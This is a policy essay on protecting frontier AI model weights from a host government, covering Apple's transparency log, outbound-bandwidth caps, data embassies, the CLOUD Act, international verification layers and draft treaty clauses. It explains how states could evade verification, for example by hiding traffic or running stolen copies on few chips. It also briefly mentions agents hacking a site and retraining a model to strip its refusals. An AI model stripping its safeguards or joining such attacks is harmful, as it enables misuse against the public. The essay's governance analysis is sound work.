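Attestation is only as trustworthy as the list of approved software, so someone has to check that list. A *transparency log* is a public record that lets a company add entries but not remove them without outsiders noticing. Apple has run one since 2024 for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle requests too demanding for an iPhone.

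Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how Apple records the measurement of every version of its server software in a public log. Before an iPhone sends a request, it checks the server's attestation and encrypts the request only for servers whose measurement matches an entry in the log. Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of the entry, or sooner if it releases a related update. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, outsiders can check that the log is consistent, download each release and run it on a Mac. Apple publishes the source code for only some of the security-critical parts.

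Apple also tries to protect the hardware. It photographs each server's components in high resolution before sealing the server, and checks it again when it reaches the data centre, with an outside observer present.

In June 2026 Apple announced that the system would also run on Google's servers. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) reports that Apple keeps a similar permanent record of all the Google hardware it uses. Apple also requires at least two separate roots of trust (the keys on which attestation ultimately rests) from independent suppliers for any software that an attacker could use to extract users' data. The suppliers named in the report, Intel, Nvidia and Google, are independent companies, but they are all under the same government. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

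Apple's Private Cloud Compute is a working example of a check that people outside the company can perform on a service with a very large number of users. It protects what users type, though, and Apple did not design it to keep weights from a government.

### What the log would show after a secret order

If a government secretly ordered Apple to make its servers keep copies of users' requests, Apple could change the software and add the new version to the log. Outsiders would see the new entry at once, and could compare the two versions when Apple published the software. They might find the copying function, or miss it if it looked like an ordinary mistake. The log would not include the reason for the change, and a secrecy order could stop Apple from explaining it.

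If Apple ran the altered software without logging it, iPhones would refuse to send requests to those servers. The government could order Apple to alter this check too, and it would have to compel only Apple, because Apple writes the phones' software and is the only company that approves what the servers run. But Apple would have to send the change to customers' phones, where researchers could examine it.

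This improves on a warrant canary because the log records every software change, whatever the company's lawyers advise. But most entries would be harmless updates, so B would need engineers who could read each one properly, as Britain had for Huawei's code.

For weights, the key holders would do the checking that phones do in Apple's system. Each would release its share of the key only to a server running logged software. Each would also run its own checking program, not one written by A's company, so A could not remove the check by compelling the company. The holders would also need to read new software before approving it, because copying the weights takes less than a day. Under Apple's 90-day rule, B might find a copying function three months after an agency had used it.

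Two of the ways Apple limits the damage from a tampered server would not carry over to weights. Apple spreads requests so that no single machine can read more than a small portion of them, and it prevents anyone from steering a chosen person's requests to a tampered one. But every server that runs a model, or at least every small group of servers, needs all the weights, so a single successful attack could be enough to expose them.

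The other difference is that a user's request starts on the user's own phone and goes only to approved servers, while the weights start with the developer. *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that designs like Apple's put users' questions beyond the reach of a subpoena and also help protect weights, because a developer can send them to the servers encrypted. These designs do help protect the copies on the servers, but an official can still ask the developer for the original.

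### Limiting what leaves the building

Some locks do not depend on trustworthy chips. For example, a verifier could limit how much data leaves a sealed data centre. The limit could let out a model's replies, which are short pieces of text, while slowing the removal of its very large weights file. Sending one terabyte takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second and about 93 days at 1 megabit a second.

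The limit must still let the company serve its customers. The table assumes 50 tokens a second per customer and four bytes per token. Real replies also carry formatting, so the table's customer numbers are somewhat too high.

| Limit on outbound data | Time to send one terabyte | Customers served at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | about 600 |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | about 6,000 |
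| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | about 60,000 |

A limit of 1 megabit would suit a model that a company uses only internally or has released to a small group of testers. A popular chatbot would need much more. Splitting the service among many buildings would not solve this, because 100 buildings with a limit of 1 megabit each can together send out as much as one building with a limit of 100 megabits. Each building would also hold its own copy of the weights, so B would have to watch the doors of every building.

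An agency that wanted to stay hidden could use only part of the connection. If it could disguise a tenth of the traffic on a 1-megabit-per-second link, sending out a terabyte would take about two and a half years, and the model would probably be out of date by then. A service that produced pictures, video or long computer programs would give the agency more traffic to hide in, because these take up far more data than chat.

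Scher and Thiergart describe a related limit for a different purpose. Chips would be put in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection would be enough for text replies but not for joining a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could build this with small changes to existing equipment, and without letting the verifier see the company's code. They also suggest using strong security to keep weights from leaving a data centre, and then monitoring the data centre closely.

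B would have to confirm that the limit was real and that no other cable left the building. Cankaya suggests parts simple enough for both sides to inspect. An optical splitter, made by fusing two glass fibres, sends the same light to both sides. One-way links prevent data from flowing back along a line meant only for incoming messages. Neither device contains a processor that could hide anything, and either side could take a sample to its own laboratory. Cankaya would also like inspectors to recompute outgoing traffic from the work the company has declared, which would expose weights hidden among the replies. He asks other engineers whether this is feasible, because a data centre sends out much besides the model's answers. His paper is a proposal published to attract criticism, and B would need to see the system survive serious attempts to defeat it.

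None of these limits stops someone from copying the weights to a drive and carrying it out. B would need people at the exits as well as equipment on the cables. Baker and colleagues describe such checks for computer rooms that two rival states share, where one state's guards make sure that operators don't leave with storage devices. The CIA's loss of its hacking tools suggests that B should not leave these checks to the host's own guards. Inspectors would also have to erase or destroy any part of broken equipment that could hold data before it leaves the site.

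If A's police arrived with a warrant, B's inspectors could hardly stop them. If A let the inspectors keep communicating, they could report that officers had entered and that a drive had left the building. The sealed building would mainly alert B to copying by the host government, perhaps too late to protect the weights.

### Training, saved checkpoints and research copies

All these locks work only once a finished model is inside a protected system, and most of the opportunities to copy it come earlier. During training, thousands of chips hold the weights and constantly update them. Developers save the state of the model at intervals, in files called checkpoints, so that a breakdown doesn't ruin months of work. A 90-day run that saved one every three hours would produce 720 of them. The company would delete many, but an official could copy any late checkpoint that remained and have a model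 nearly as good as the finished one.

After training, staff make working copies of the model. Some engineers retrain it to follow instructions, others test it for dangerous abilities or study its internal calculations, and many need to change their software several times a day. Pattern Labs and Anthropic limit their design to models in use, not training or research, and warn that a badly protected backup could defeat it. For the most dangerous models, their paper raises the stricter possibility of isolating the weights from the start of training so that even the owner can't read them directly.

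This arrangement would be the most useful to B, since the company would have nothing to hand over. It would also be hard on the company, because every program that touched the weights, even an experiment a researcher wrote that morning, would need approval and a log entry. Approvers would slow the research if they were careful and might miss something if they rushed. A developer racing foreign rivals is unlikely to accept this unless those rivals accept it too.

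Inspectors would have to be in the building before training began and know that the company was not training the model anywhere else. Otherwise, the company could train an identical copy elsewhere or move a checkpoint out before the doors were sealed. Locks fitted later could not show B whether this had happened, so the scheme would have to start with the next model and exclude every model whose weights have already been on ordinary servers.

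## Storing weights under foreign custody or legal immunity

The host government can get past most technical locks because it controls the building where the model runs. A company could instead keep its weights in another country, or in premises that its government has promised not to enter.

### Why moving the files may not be enough

If an American AI company moved its weights to a data centre in Ireland, it would still control them, and a US court could order its managers in the United States to retrieve them. American courts have long enforced subpoenas for documents that companies keep abroad. A Chinese company with servers in Ireland would be similarly subject to orders from Beijing.

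The CLOUD Act of 2018 applies this principle to files that cloud companies hold for other people. Microsoft had refused to hand over a customer's emails stored in Ireland, and Congress changed the law before the Supreme Court could rule on whether an American warrant covered them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* explains. Under *18 U.S.C. § 2713*, a provider must now produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether that data is inside or outside the United States.

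The section covers only companies that carry communications or provide storage and processing to the public, and only the contents of communications and information about a customer. A French developer's weights on Microsoft's servers in Paris could therefore fall within it, but an American developer's weights on its own servers would not. Prosecutors would demand those from the developer directly. The Act also does not remove the need for a warrant or other legal process, so it does not give an intelligence agency a general right to collect models.

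Congress did not define "control". *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020) examines this gap. In other lawsuits, some American courts ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain a document, and others ask whether it could obtain it in practice. The definition matters for European cloud providers because, as Inside Privacy (2019) points out, prosecutors can serve a demand on a provider's American subsidiary, and the demand can include data held by the parent if the subsidiary controls it. To stay clear of American demands, a custodian would need to avoid having a US subsidiary, and probably most American business too.

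The French Senate's *Convocation* (2025) summoned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, to a hearing on public purchasing on 10 June 2025. He said under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's consent, but added that such a transfer had never happened, as PPC Land reported. ActuIA quotes the company's position as "If we are compelled, we provide the data".

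The admission is good evidence about the law, because Microsoft had a strong commercial reason to give the guarantee. Its assurance about the past is no better evidence than any other company's denial. Executive Order 12333 governs what intelligence agencies may do and gives them no power to compel a company, so a later French Senate report was wrong to include it among the American rules that let officials compel cloud providers.

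### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

The strongest legal protection for files on foreign soil is an arrangement between two friendly governments. Estonia runs most public services online, and after cyberattacks in 2007 and Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, it wanted copies of its essential records abroad. It tried Microsoft's public cloud in 2014 but did not get the control it wanted, according to *Why this tiny Baltic nation is building a digital embassy* (Talmazan, 2019). In June 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep the copies in a state-provided server room there, known as a *data embassy*. The room cost Estonia €200,000 to €300,000 a year as of 2019.

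The agreement's text is in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation* (2017), the bill Luxembourg's government put to its parliament. Article 3 exempts the room that holds Estonia's data from search and seizure, and bars every Luxembourg official, including judges, soldiers and police, from entering without Estonia's approval. Article 5 protects the equipment from legal process. Article 6 treats the data as Estonian state archives, which Luxembourg may not search or seize, and forbids Luxembourg to censor or intercept the room's communications. Luxembourg must also guard the room as well as it guards its own.

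Luxembourg may assume it has approval to enter in a fire or another emergency that needs immediate action. Either country can end the agreement with 24 months' notice, and Luxembourg must then return the files and equipment only to Estonia's representative. Disputes go to three arbitrators. If the two countries haven't appointed them after three months, they can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to step in.

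The bill's explanatory notes state that the centre is not an embassy in law and that the agreement gives no immunity to people. The agreement's commitments to Estonia cover one room, and Luxembourg law still applies where international and EU law leave gaps. Officials have sometimes overstated the centre's legal status. Estonia's chief information officer told Talmazan that "it's our territory, our jurisdiction", and the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg* also calls such centres sovereign territory.

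The agreement does not specify who holds the encryption keys. It lets Estonia use any code for official communications, and Estonia owns the equipment, so Estonia presumably keeps the keys. In DW's *World's first 'data embassy'*, the head of Estonia's state cloud department said that Estonia wanted "the control" in its own hands. Encryption would give Estonia some protection if Luxembourg broke the agreement, at least for backup copies not in use.

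People who worked on Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg told Kolessova (2023, *Estonia's Data Embassy Initiative*) that the host had to be a friendly state, preferably in the EU and NATO, and one mentioned the risk that relations could sour. The two countries extended their contract in 2023. But the arrangement has never had to work between rivals, and Luxembourg has little reason to want the data it hosts, such as Estonia's land registry.

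Monaco opened a data embassy in Luxembourg in 2021 and chose Amazon's cloud technology for it, according to Kolessova. Luxembourg's promise of immunity doesn't bind the United States, so if Amazon controls any of Monaco's data, an American court could order the company to produce it without anyone entering the data embassy.

### The Saudi draft and other Gulf offers

In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law, which would offer something similar to many foreign customers. *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies* (Meenagh, Koroleva and Imam, 2025) describes three kinds of hub. A foreign government would run a "private hub" for its own use under its own laws, after signing an agreement with Saudi Arabia. A separate operator would run an "extended hub" under a foreign government's laws. In a "virtual hub", a cloud company would serve ordinary customers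 under the laws of a chosen foreign state. That state's courts would have jurisdiction over the customers' content, and Saudi courts would assist them.

The draft appears not to have become law. Consultation closed in May 2025, and Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026) described the draft in January as not yet enacted. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy* (2026), a July survey, lists several new Saudi AI policies and drafts but not the hub law.

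Even if the draft passed, it would not keep a company's own government out. If an American company chose American law for its virtual hub, American courts would have jurisdiction over the hub, and Saudi courts might help them. Bahrain already has a law of this type. According to Kolessova, data that a foreign customer stores in Bahrain falls under the law of the customer's home country, and Bahraini authorities can enforce that country's orders for access. These laws suit customers who trust their own governments, but a rival state would want a law that keeps the company's government out.

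G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, also offers "digital embassies" to foreign governments. Its independence from Washington is doubtful because it needs American chips. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026) reports that G42 can buy advanced chips without an export licence until 6 April 2027. After that it may have to become a US company or ask for permission, though the rule does not specify what becoming one would involve. If G42 became a US company, the CLOUD Act could apply to files it held for others.

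A custodian in the Gulf would also have to survive attacks. Strikes hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, and in September Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept in only one of its zones there. A custodian would therefore need a second copy elsewhere, which someone would also have to guard.

### A custodian outside state A

If state A's company followed Estonia's example, with A's government as the guest, the agreement would prevent Luxembourg from accessing the weights but leave A's government with full access. A's government would be excluded only if someone other than A or its company held both the legal immunity and the keys.

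A custodian in a third country, C, could store the weights and run the model, while the company and its customers used it over the internet. The company's engineers would have to give up their administrator accounts, because A could order them to download the weights. They would have to send their changes to the custodian, which would check and install them.

A could still copy the weights before they left the country. C's government could also copy them without A or B noticing, perhaps by serving a secret order on the custodian. A treaty could forbid this, as Luxembourg's does, but A and B would both have to trust C to comply. They might accept that if C had few uses for a leading model and would lose a lot if it were no longer trusted as a host. C would gain fees and investment. A would agree only if B's best models went into similar custody.

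An international organisation might be a better custodian than a private company. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, already owns a reserve of reactor fuel that it keeps at a plant in Kazakhstan, so states sometimes accept such arrangements on their soil. An international organisation's staff can have legal immunity, which the Estonian agreement does not provide. Immunity would protect guards from questioning by C's police and from threats of prosecution for telling A and B about a break-in. However, the agency's usual stock checks would not reveal that someone had copied a file.

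### Protected premises inside state A

If A refused to send its most valuable model abroad, it could let an international body run a sealed data centre on A's territory and promise not to enter it. A's company would keep using the model nearby, and A could prevent B from removing the weights. A would probably accept this more readily than a foreign custodian, particularly if B opened an equivalent centre.

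A's agents could still bribe the staff, break in, or send people in with the fire brigade. The emergency exception is reasonable for land records that Luxembourg doesn't want, but a government that wanted a model could use it to get in. The equipment could erase its keys whenever someone opened it without permission, and the centre could later use secret sharing to rebuild the keys from shares held abroad and restore the model. A would have to accept that a real fire might stop the service for days.

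The centre would also need inspectors inside, working for B or the international body. According to Kalantar (2017), *Estonia to open world's first virtual data embassy*, nobody works in Estonia's room, so Estonia would depend on alarms and Luxembourg's guards to learn of an entry. Inspectors would notice more and could report it. If B lost contact with them, it would know that something was wrong, though perhaps not whether the cause was a raid or a power cut.

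The exit terms would also need to change. Luxembourg must return Estonia's files when the agreement ends, but returning a model to A's company would give A's government access to it. B would want the custodian to destroy the weights, and A would be unlikely to agree to lose a model that had cost its company hundreds of millions of dollars. They might settle on a long notice period, since a model that was two years old when A recovered it would matter much less.

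### A laboratory that both states run

A and B could also train a model together. Each would have its own staff and guards in the building, much as in the shared computer rooms that Baker and colleagues describe. If the building were in A, A's police could still enter, but B's staff would see them.

Staff from both countries would need to work with the model, so either government might get a copy through its own people. A joint laboratory would therefore suit a promise of equal access better than a promise that neither government has the weights. If both governments could use the model openly, B would no longer need proof that A lacked it. B would still worry that A had taken a copy home to retrain for weapons work. An employee could carry a copy out on a drive, or it could leave without any visible sign.

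People often suggest CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, as a model for international AI research. Its founding convention forbids military work and requires it to publish its results. An AI laboratory that published its weights would not need to guard them, but if its models were too dangerous to publish, it would need custody rules, which CERN has never needed.

A's reasons for joining would be the chance to watch B's best researchers and to share the cost. A country with a clear lead would have much less reason to join. A joint laboratory also would not show that A's companies had stopped training better models elsewhere.

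### A promise from the government that controls the ground

The main objection to legal immunity is that it depends on the government it is meant to restrain. A controls the roads, the power supply and the police around the building. If B doesn't trust A's promise not to take the weights, it is hard to see why B should trust A's promise not to enter the room where they are stored.

The best reply is that a break-in is easier to notice than a secret order. In April 2024 Ecuadorian police forced their way into the Mexican embassy in Quito to arrest a former vice-president. Mexico knew immediately, broke off diplomatic relations and sued Ecuador at the International Court of Justice. If the police had served a secret order on a company, Mexico might never have found out. Immunity also removes A's best excuse, that its officials were only applying their own laws.

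However, governments have also secretly got into embassies that had diplomatic immunity and their own guards. In 1984 American technicians found Soviet listening devices in 16 typewriters from the US embassy in Moscow and the consulate in Leningrad, some of which had been there for about eight years. American agencies reportedly dug a tunnel under the Soviet embassy in Washington to eavesdrop on it.

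The value of the reply depends on whether A has to enter the building to get the weights. Suppose B starts with a 30 per cent suspicion that A has them, and the guards would notice 80 per cent of entries. If A could get the file only by entering, a year without an incident would lower B's suspicion to 7.9 per cent. If half of all secret copies were made before the file reached the building, the same year would lower it only to 20.5 per cent. The percentages are invented, but the gap between them is a strong reason to train the model inside the protected building.

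## Agreements that do not depend on ruling out host access

B could assume that A's government can get anything A's companies have, rather than try to prove that A's intelligence service lacks the weights. It could then treat the state and its companies as one party and negotiate over what that party does with its models. A secret order from the government to a company would matter much less, because A would answer for the conduct of both.

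Two teams have worked out how states could check agreements of this kind. Scher and Thiergart expect governments to be heavily involved in the most advanced AI projects, and assume that a state might spend billions of dollars on evading the checks. Baker and colleagues allow for the inspected party to be a government that controls the companies on its territory. Both teams focus on AI chips, which take up far more room than a weights file and are easier to count.

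### Keeping the weights in a few monitored buildings

Some agreements would require B to know how A runs a model, for example to confirm that nobody is using it to design weapons. Scher and Thiergart say that B must then know about every running copy, and every copy must have the agreed monitoring. They find it most promising to keep the weights in a small number of closely watched data centres, perhaps the one that trained the model and a few others. The security would have to hold against insiders working for the host country, which they estimate would take one to five years to achieve. MIRI's *Summary*, a later digest of the paper from the institute that published it, also calls the task difficult but possibly doable.

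This method still depends on ruling out host access. If A's service copied the weights during training, B could monitor every request in the official buildings and still miss the service's own use. Scher and Thiergart mention a speculative way around this, in which a monitored centre would do a small but essential part of the model's calculations, such as one of its layers. Nobody could then run the model without the centre, unless the service had also copied that layer or could reproduce it.

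### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues track computing power instead. Each state would declare its large groups of AI chips and what it uses them for. B would then check four things:

- The chips really did the declared work.
- That work complies with the agreement.
- The declared chips did no other large job.
- A has no large groups of chips that it failed to declare.

A state that wanted to cheat would target the weakest of these checks, so the scheme would be about as good as that check. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways, or "layers", of making the checks.

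| Layer | How it would work | Readiness, according to Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record and sign what they do | Some versions are common, but a determined state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined sample the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Meters record power use, and trusted computers rerun samples of the declared work | Possible to add to existing chips, but with unsolved technical problems |
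| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in private | Usable with little preparation; effectiveness unclear |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Usable with little preparation; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Each state's agencies look for violations | Already in use; effectiveness unclear |

Only the last three layers were close to usable when Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025. They expected that a state could get around the technical layers until research had advanced substantially. One leading type of monitoring device received only $4.1 million in grants in 2024. Scher and Thiergart likewise thought that most methods needed years of research, although inspectors could start counting chips in declared data centres almost immediately if governments let them in. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI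 Governance*, judge that states can't yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after about five years of serious effort. They assume throughout that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI in secret.

Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. They also say it doesn't necessarily cover AI companies' general cybersecurity, which a weight-security obligation would govern. Some layers of the scheme could still help with that. For instance, whistleblowers could tell B whether most of a company's staff follow its security rules.

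### What A's intelligence service could do with its copy

Suppose A's service already has the weights of a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold the file. Sixteen, the number in two standard AI servers, would leave some memory for running the model. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts. At that rate, 16 would draw 19 kilowatts, about as much as 18 American homes.

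Suppose also that the 16 chips together produce 2,000 tokens a second, which is probably an underestimate for an efficient system. Forty analysts could then use the model at once, each receiving 50 tokens a second. Alternatively, the service could process 172,800 intercepted messages a day, using 1,000 tokens on each.

| Use of the secret copy | H100s needed | Would checks on thousands of chips catch it? |
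|---|---|---|
| 40 analysts at once | 16 | No |
| 700 AI agents at once | 280 | No |
| 6 million messages a day | about 560 | No |
| 50 million messages a day | about 4,600 | Possibly, if it went on for months |
| Training a much better model | tens of thousands or more | Probably, if B can find the chips |

The second and third rows match real operations. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, according to a Reuters report that VOA cites. The NSA's MUSCULAR programme was collecting roughly six million records a day in early 2013. On these assumptions, a scheme that looks for thousands of chips would miss a serious cyberattack or a substantial surveillance programme. It would normally also miss the retraining of the copy to remove its refusals. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this gap, noting that a leading model may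 not have to run at scale to be dangerous.

B could ask for a lower threshold, but inspectors would then have to visit universities, ordinary companies and many military sites. Scher and Thiergart think that controlling who runs a particular model might be feasible, though very difficult, if the model needs more than about 64 advanced chips, and is probably infeasible if it runs on consumer hardware.

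The larger uses might also go undetected. Scher and Thiergart believe that a state could hide a cluster of 5,000 chips if it already had the chips. They would therefore track chips from the factories, fewer than 20 of which make the advanced kind. They also cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If the computing needed to run a model fell at the same rate, the job that needs 4,600 chips today would need about 510 in two years.

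### What employees could tell inspectors

Whistleblowers and interviews could give B direct evidence of host access, because somebody usually has to approve the order, hand over the file or install the model. Baker and colleagues rely on large projects having many witnesses. OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for its Gemini models.

A secret handover needs far fewer people. Suppose that everyone who knew of a violation had an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it within a year. If 287 people knew, the chance of at least one report would be 99.7 per cent. If five knew, it would be 9.6 per cent. By the same calculation as for a company's denial, a year of silence would then lower a 30 per cent suspicion only to 27.9 per cent. The real chance of a report might be lower, since officials would choose five people they trusted. If the service tapped a cable,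 nobody at the company would know.

The people who do know may also commit a serious crime by speaking. American law on passing defence information to a foreign government and China's law on state secrets both carry maximum penalties of life imprisonment or death. US whistleblower laws protect intelligence staff who report to inspectors general or to Congress, but not anyone who reports to the Chinese government.

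Baker and colleagues propose several protections against a state that wants to silence its citizens. A would regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that B's side had secured, because secure internet channels don't protect an employee whom A is filming or whose computer it has tampered with. Every visit would last the same time, so A's officials couldn't pick out the person who had talked. Inspectors could use publications and social media to check that A was sending the right people. They could also offer asylum, and rewards for confirmed reports.

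A and B would agree in advance which questions inspectors may ask, and A could learn from its employees if inspectors asked about trade secrets. But Baker and colleagues are unsure these measures would overcome a determined effort to limit knowledge to a few loyal people.

These protections would make it harder to identify a whistleblower, but speaking would still be illegal. A and B would each have to pass a law exempting truthful answers to inspectors on a fixed list of subjects, including whether any government agency has received a copy of the weights. B could read A's law, but A's engineers would also have to believe that their government would honour it. Intelligence services would probably resist such an exemption in both countries, so A's refusal to pass one would not be good evidence that it had a copy.

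B's intelligence agencies can look for violations without A's permission. Baker and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than from its own work. Intelligence may be B's best chance of finding a copy that only five people know about.

### Limiting use and dropping the promise

One response to all this is that host access makes weight-security promises worthless. B fears A's government more than it fears any thief, and that government is the one B can't check. Believing a false promise could even leave B worse off than having none. On this view, the agreement should regulate what A does. It might read:

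*Neither Party, nor any company under its jurisdiction, shall train or run AI models on more than 1,000 advanced chips without declaring the work. Neither Party shall use an AI model to attack the other's nuclear command systems.*

The strongest objection to a limit on computing is that many of the uses B fears could run on a few hundred chips. The limit would miss them for much the same reason that an inspection would miss the copied file. It would work better against large projects, so it suits a state that mainly worries its rival will use today's model to build a much stronger one.

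B could check the first sentence of the clause by tracking chips and inspecting data centres, within the limits Baker and colleagues describe. It could check the second only after an attack that it could trace to A. A's companies could train their models to refuse such orders, but MIRI notes that no defence yet stops a determined attacker who has the weights from getting around such training. Harack and colleagues expect rules on AI-enabled weapons to be only partly verifiable even after five years of work.

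### Keeping the promise against thieves and third countries

A weight-security promise can still be useful if B accepts that A's government may have the weights. Neither state wants its rival's best model to reach a terrorist group, a criminal gang or a third government. A also has its own commercial and military reasons to protect the file, so B has less need to police this part of the promise. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a partial precedent, because it lets five states keep their nuclear weapons but forbids them to transfer the weapons to anyone. A similar clause for AI might read:

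*Neither Party shall transfer the weights of a covered model to another state, or to any person outside its jurisdiction. A Party that learns of a theft or leak shall notify the other within 72 hours.*

The main weakness is that a copy held by A's government could leak, as the CIA's and NSA's hacking tools did, and B could not inspect the classified site where it is held. A promise that covered only the company's servers would leave out this copy, which might be less well guarded. The clause should therefore make A responsible for every copy in its jurisdiction, including those held by its agencies.

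B would have little chance of detecting a quiet transfer to one of A's allies, but it could test the company's defences and interview its security staff. If a suspicious file appeared online, B could ask A to compare its hash with the original's, although even slight retraining would change the hash. The duty to notify might also help B decide whom to blame. Baker and colleagues suggest that a host government should normally learn of a violation on its territory before foreign inspectors do, so a failure to report one could indicate that it was complicit.

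This version of the promise seems the most worthwhile of the three, because each government already largely wants to do what it would be promising.

### Accepting equal access

A and B could also agree that each government may use its own companies' models. As with a joint laboratory, neither would then have to prove that it lacks the weights, and both would have less reason to hide their copies. A clause based on declared copies might read:

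*Each Party may hold copies of covered models for government use. It shall declare the hash, location, responsible agency and purpose of each copy, and shall hold no others.*

Equal permission doesn't make two states equally powerful. If A's companies are a year ahead, A's army gets the better model. A could correct this by giving B access to A's best model, but Harack and colleagues think such sharing depends on whether the sending state can tolerate the risk of misuse, and two military rivals probably couldn't. Governments without a leading AI company would gain nothing.

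Inspectors could visit a declared site, confirm that the file has the declared hash, and count the chips. New START, the nuclear treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, similarly gave each missile a unique identifier and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Weights are much easier to copy than missiles, however, and B would depend on intelligence or informants to find an undeclared set. Scher and Thiergart advise states to build AI data centres away from sensitive military sites because inspections there are politically harder. The best-documented US government copy of a company's weights is at a nuclear weapons laboratory, where Chinese inspectors would be especially unwelcome.

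### What the US-China dialogue provides for

Published accounts of the 2026 dialogue between the United States and China describe no right for either government to inspect the other. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek account of the White House announcement, the communication channel for AI incidents had no start date, and it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other.

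Bessent expects an exchange on testing practices that would cover advanced models "before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Common tests would help with an agreement on use, since both sides would have to accept the results. B would also need proof that A was using the model B's experts had tested, and existing chips may not be secure enough to provide that proof.

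The incident channel is the part of the dialogue closest to a duty to report stolen weights, but the experts VOA interviewed had other events in mind. Triolo thought one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shut down a hospital. The theft of weights that nobody had yet used might not fit either description.
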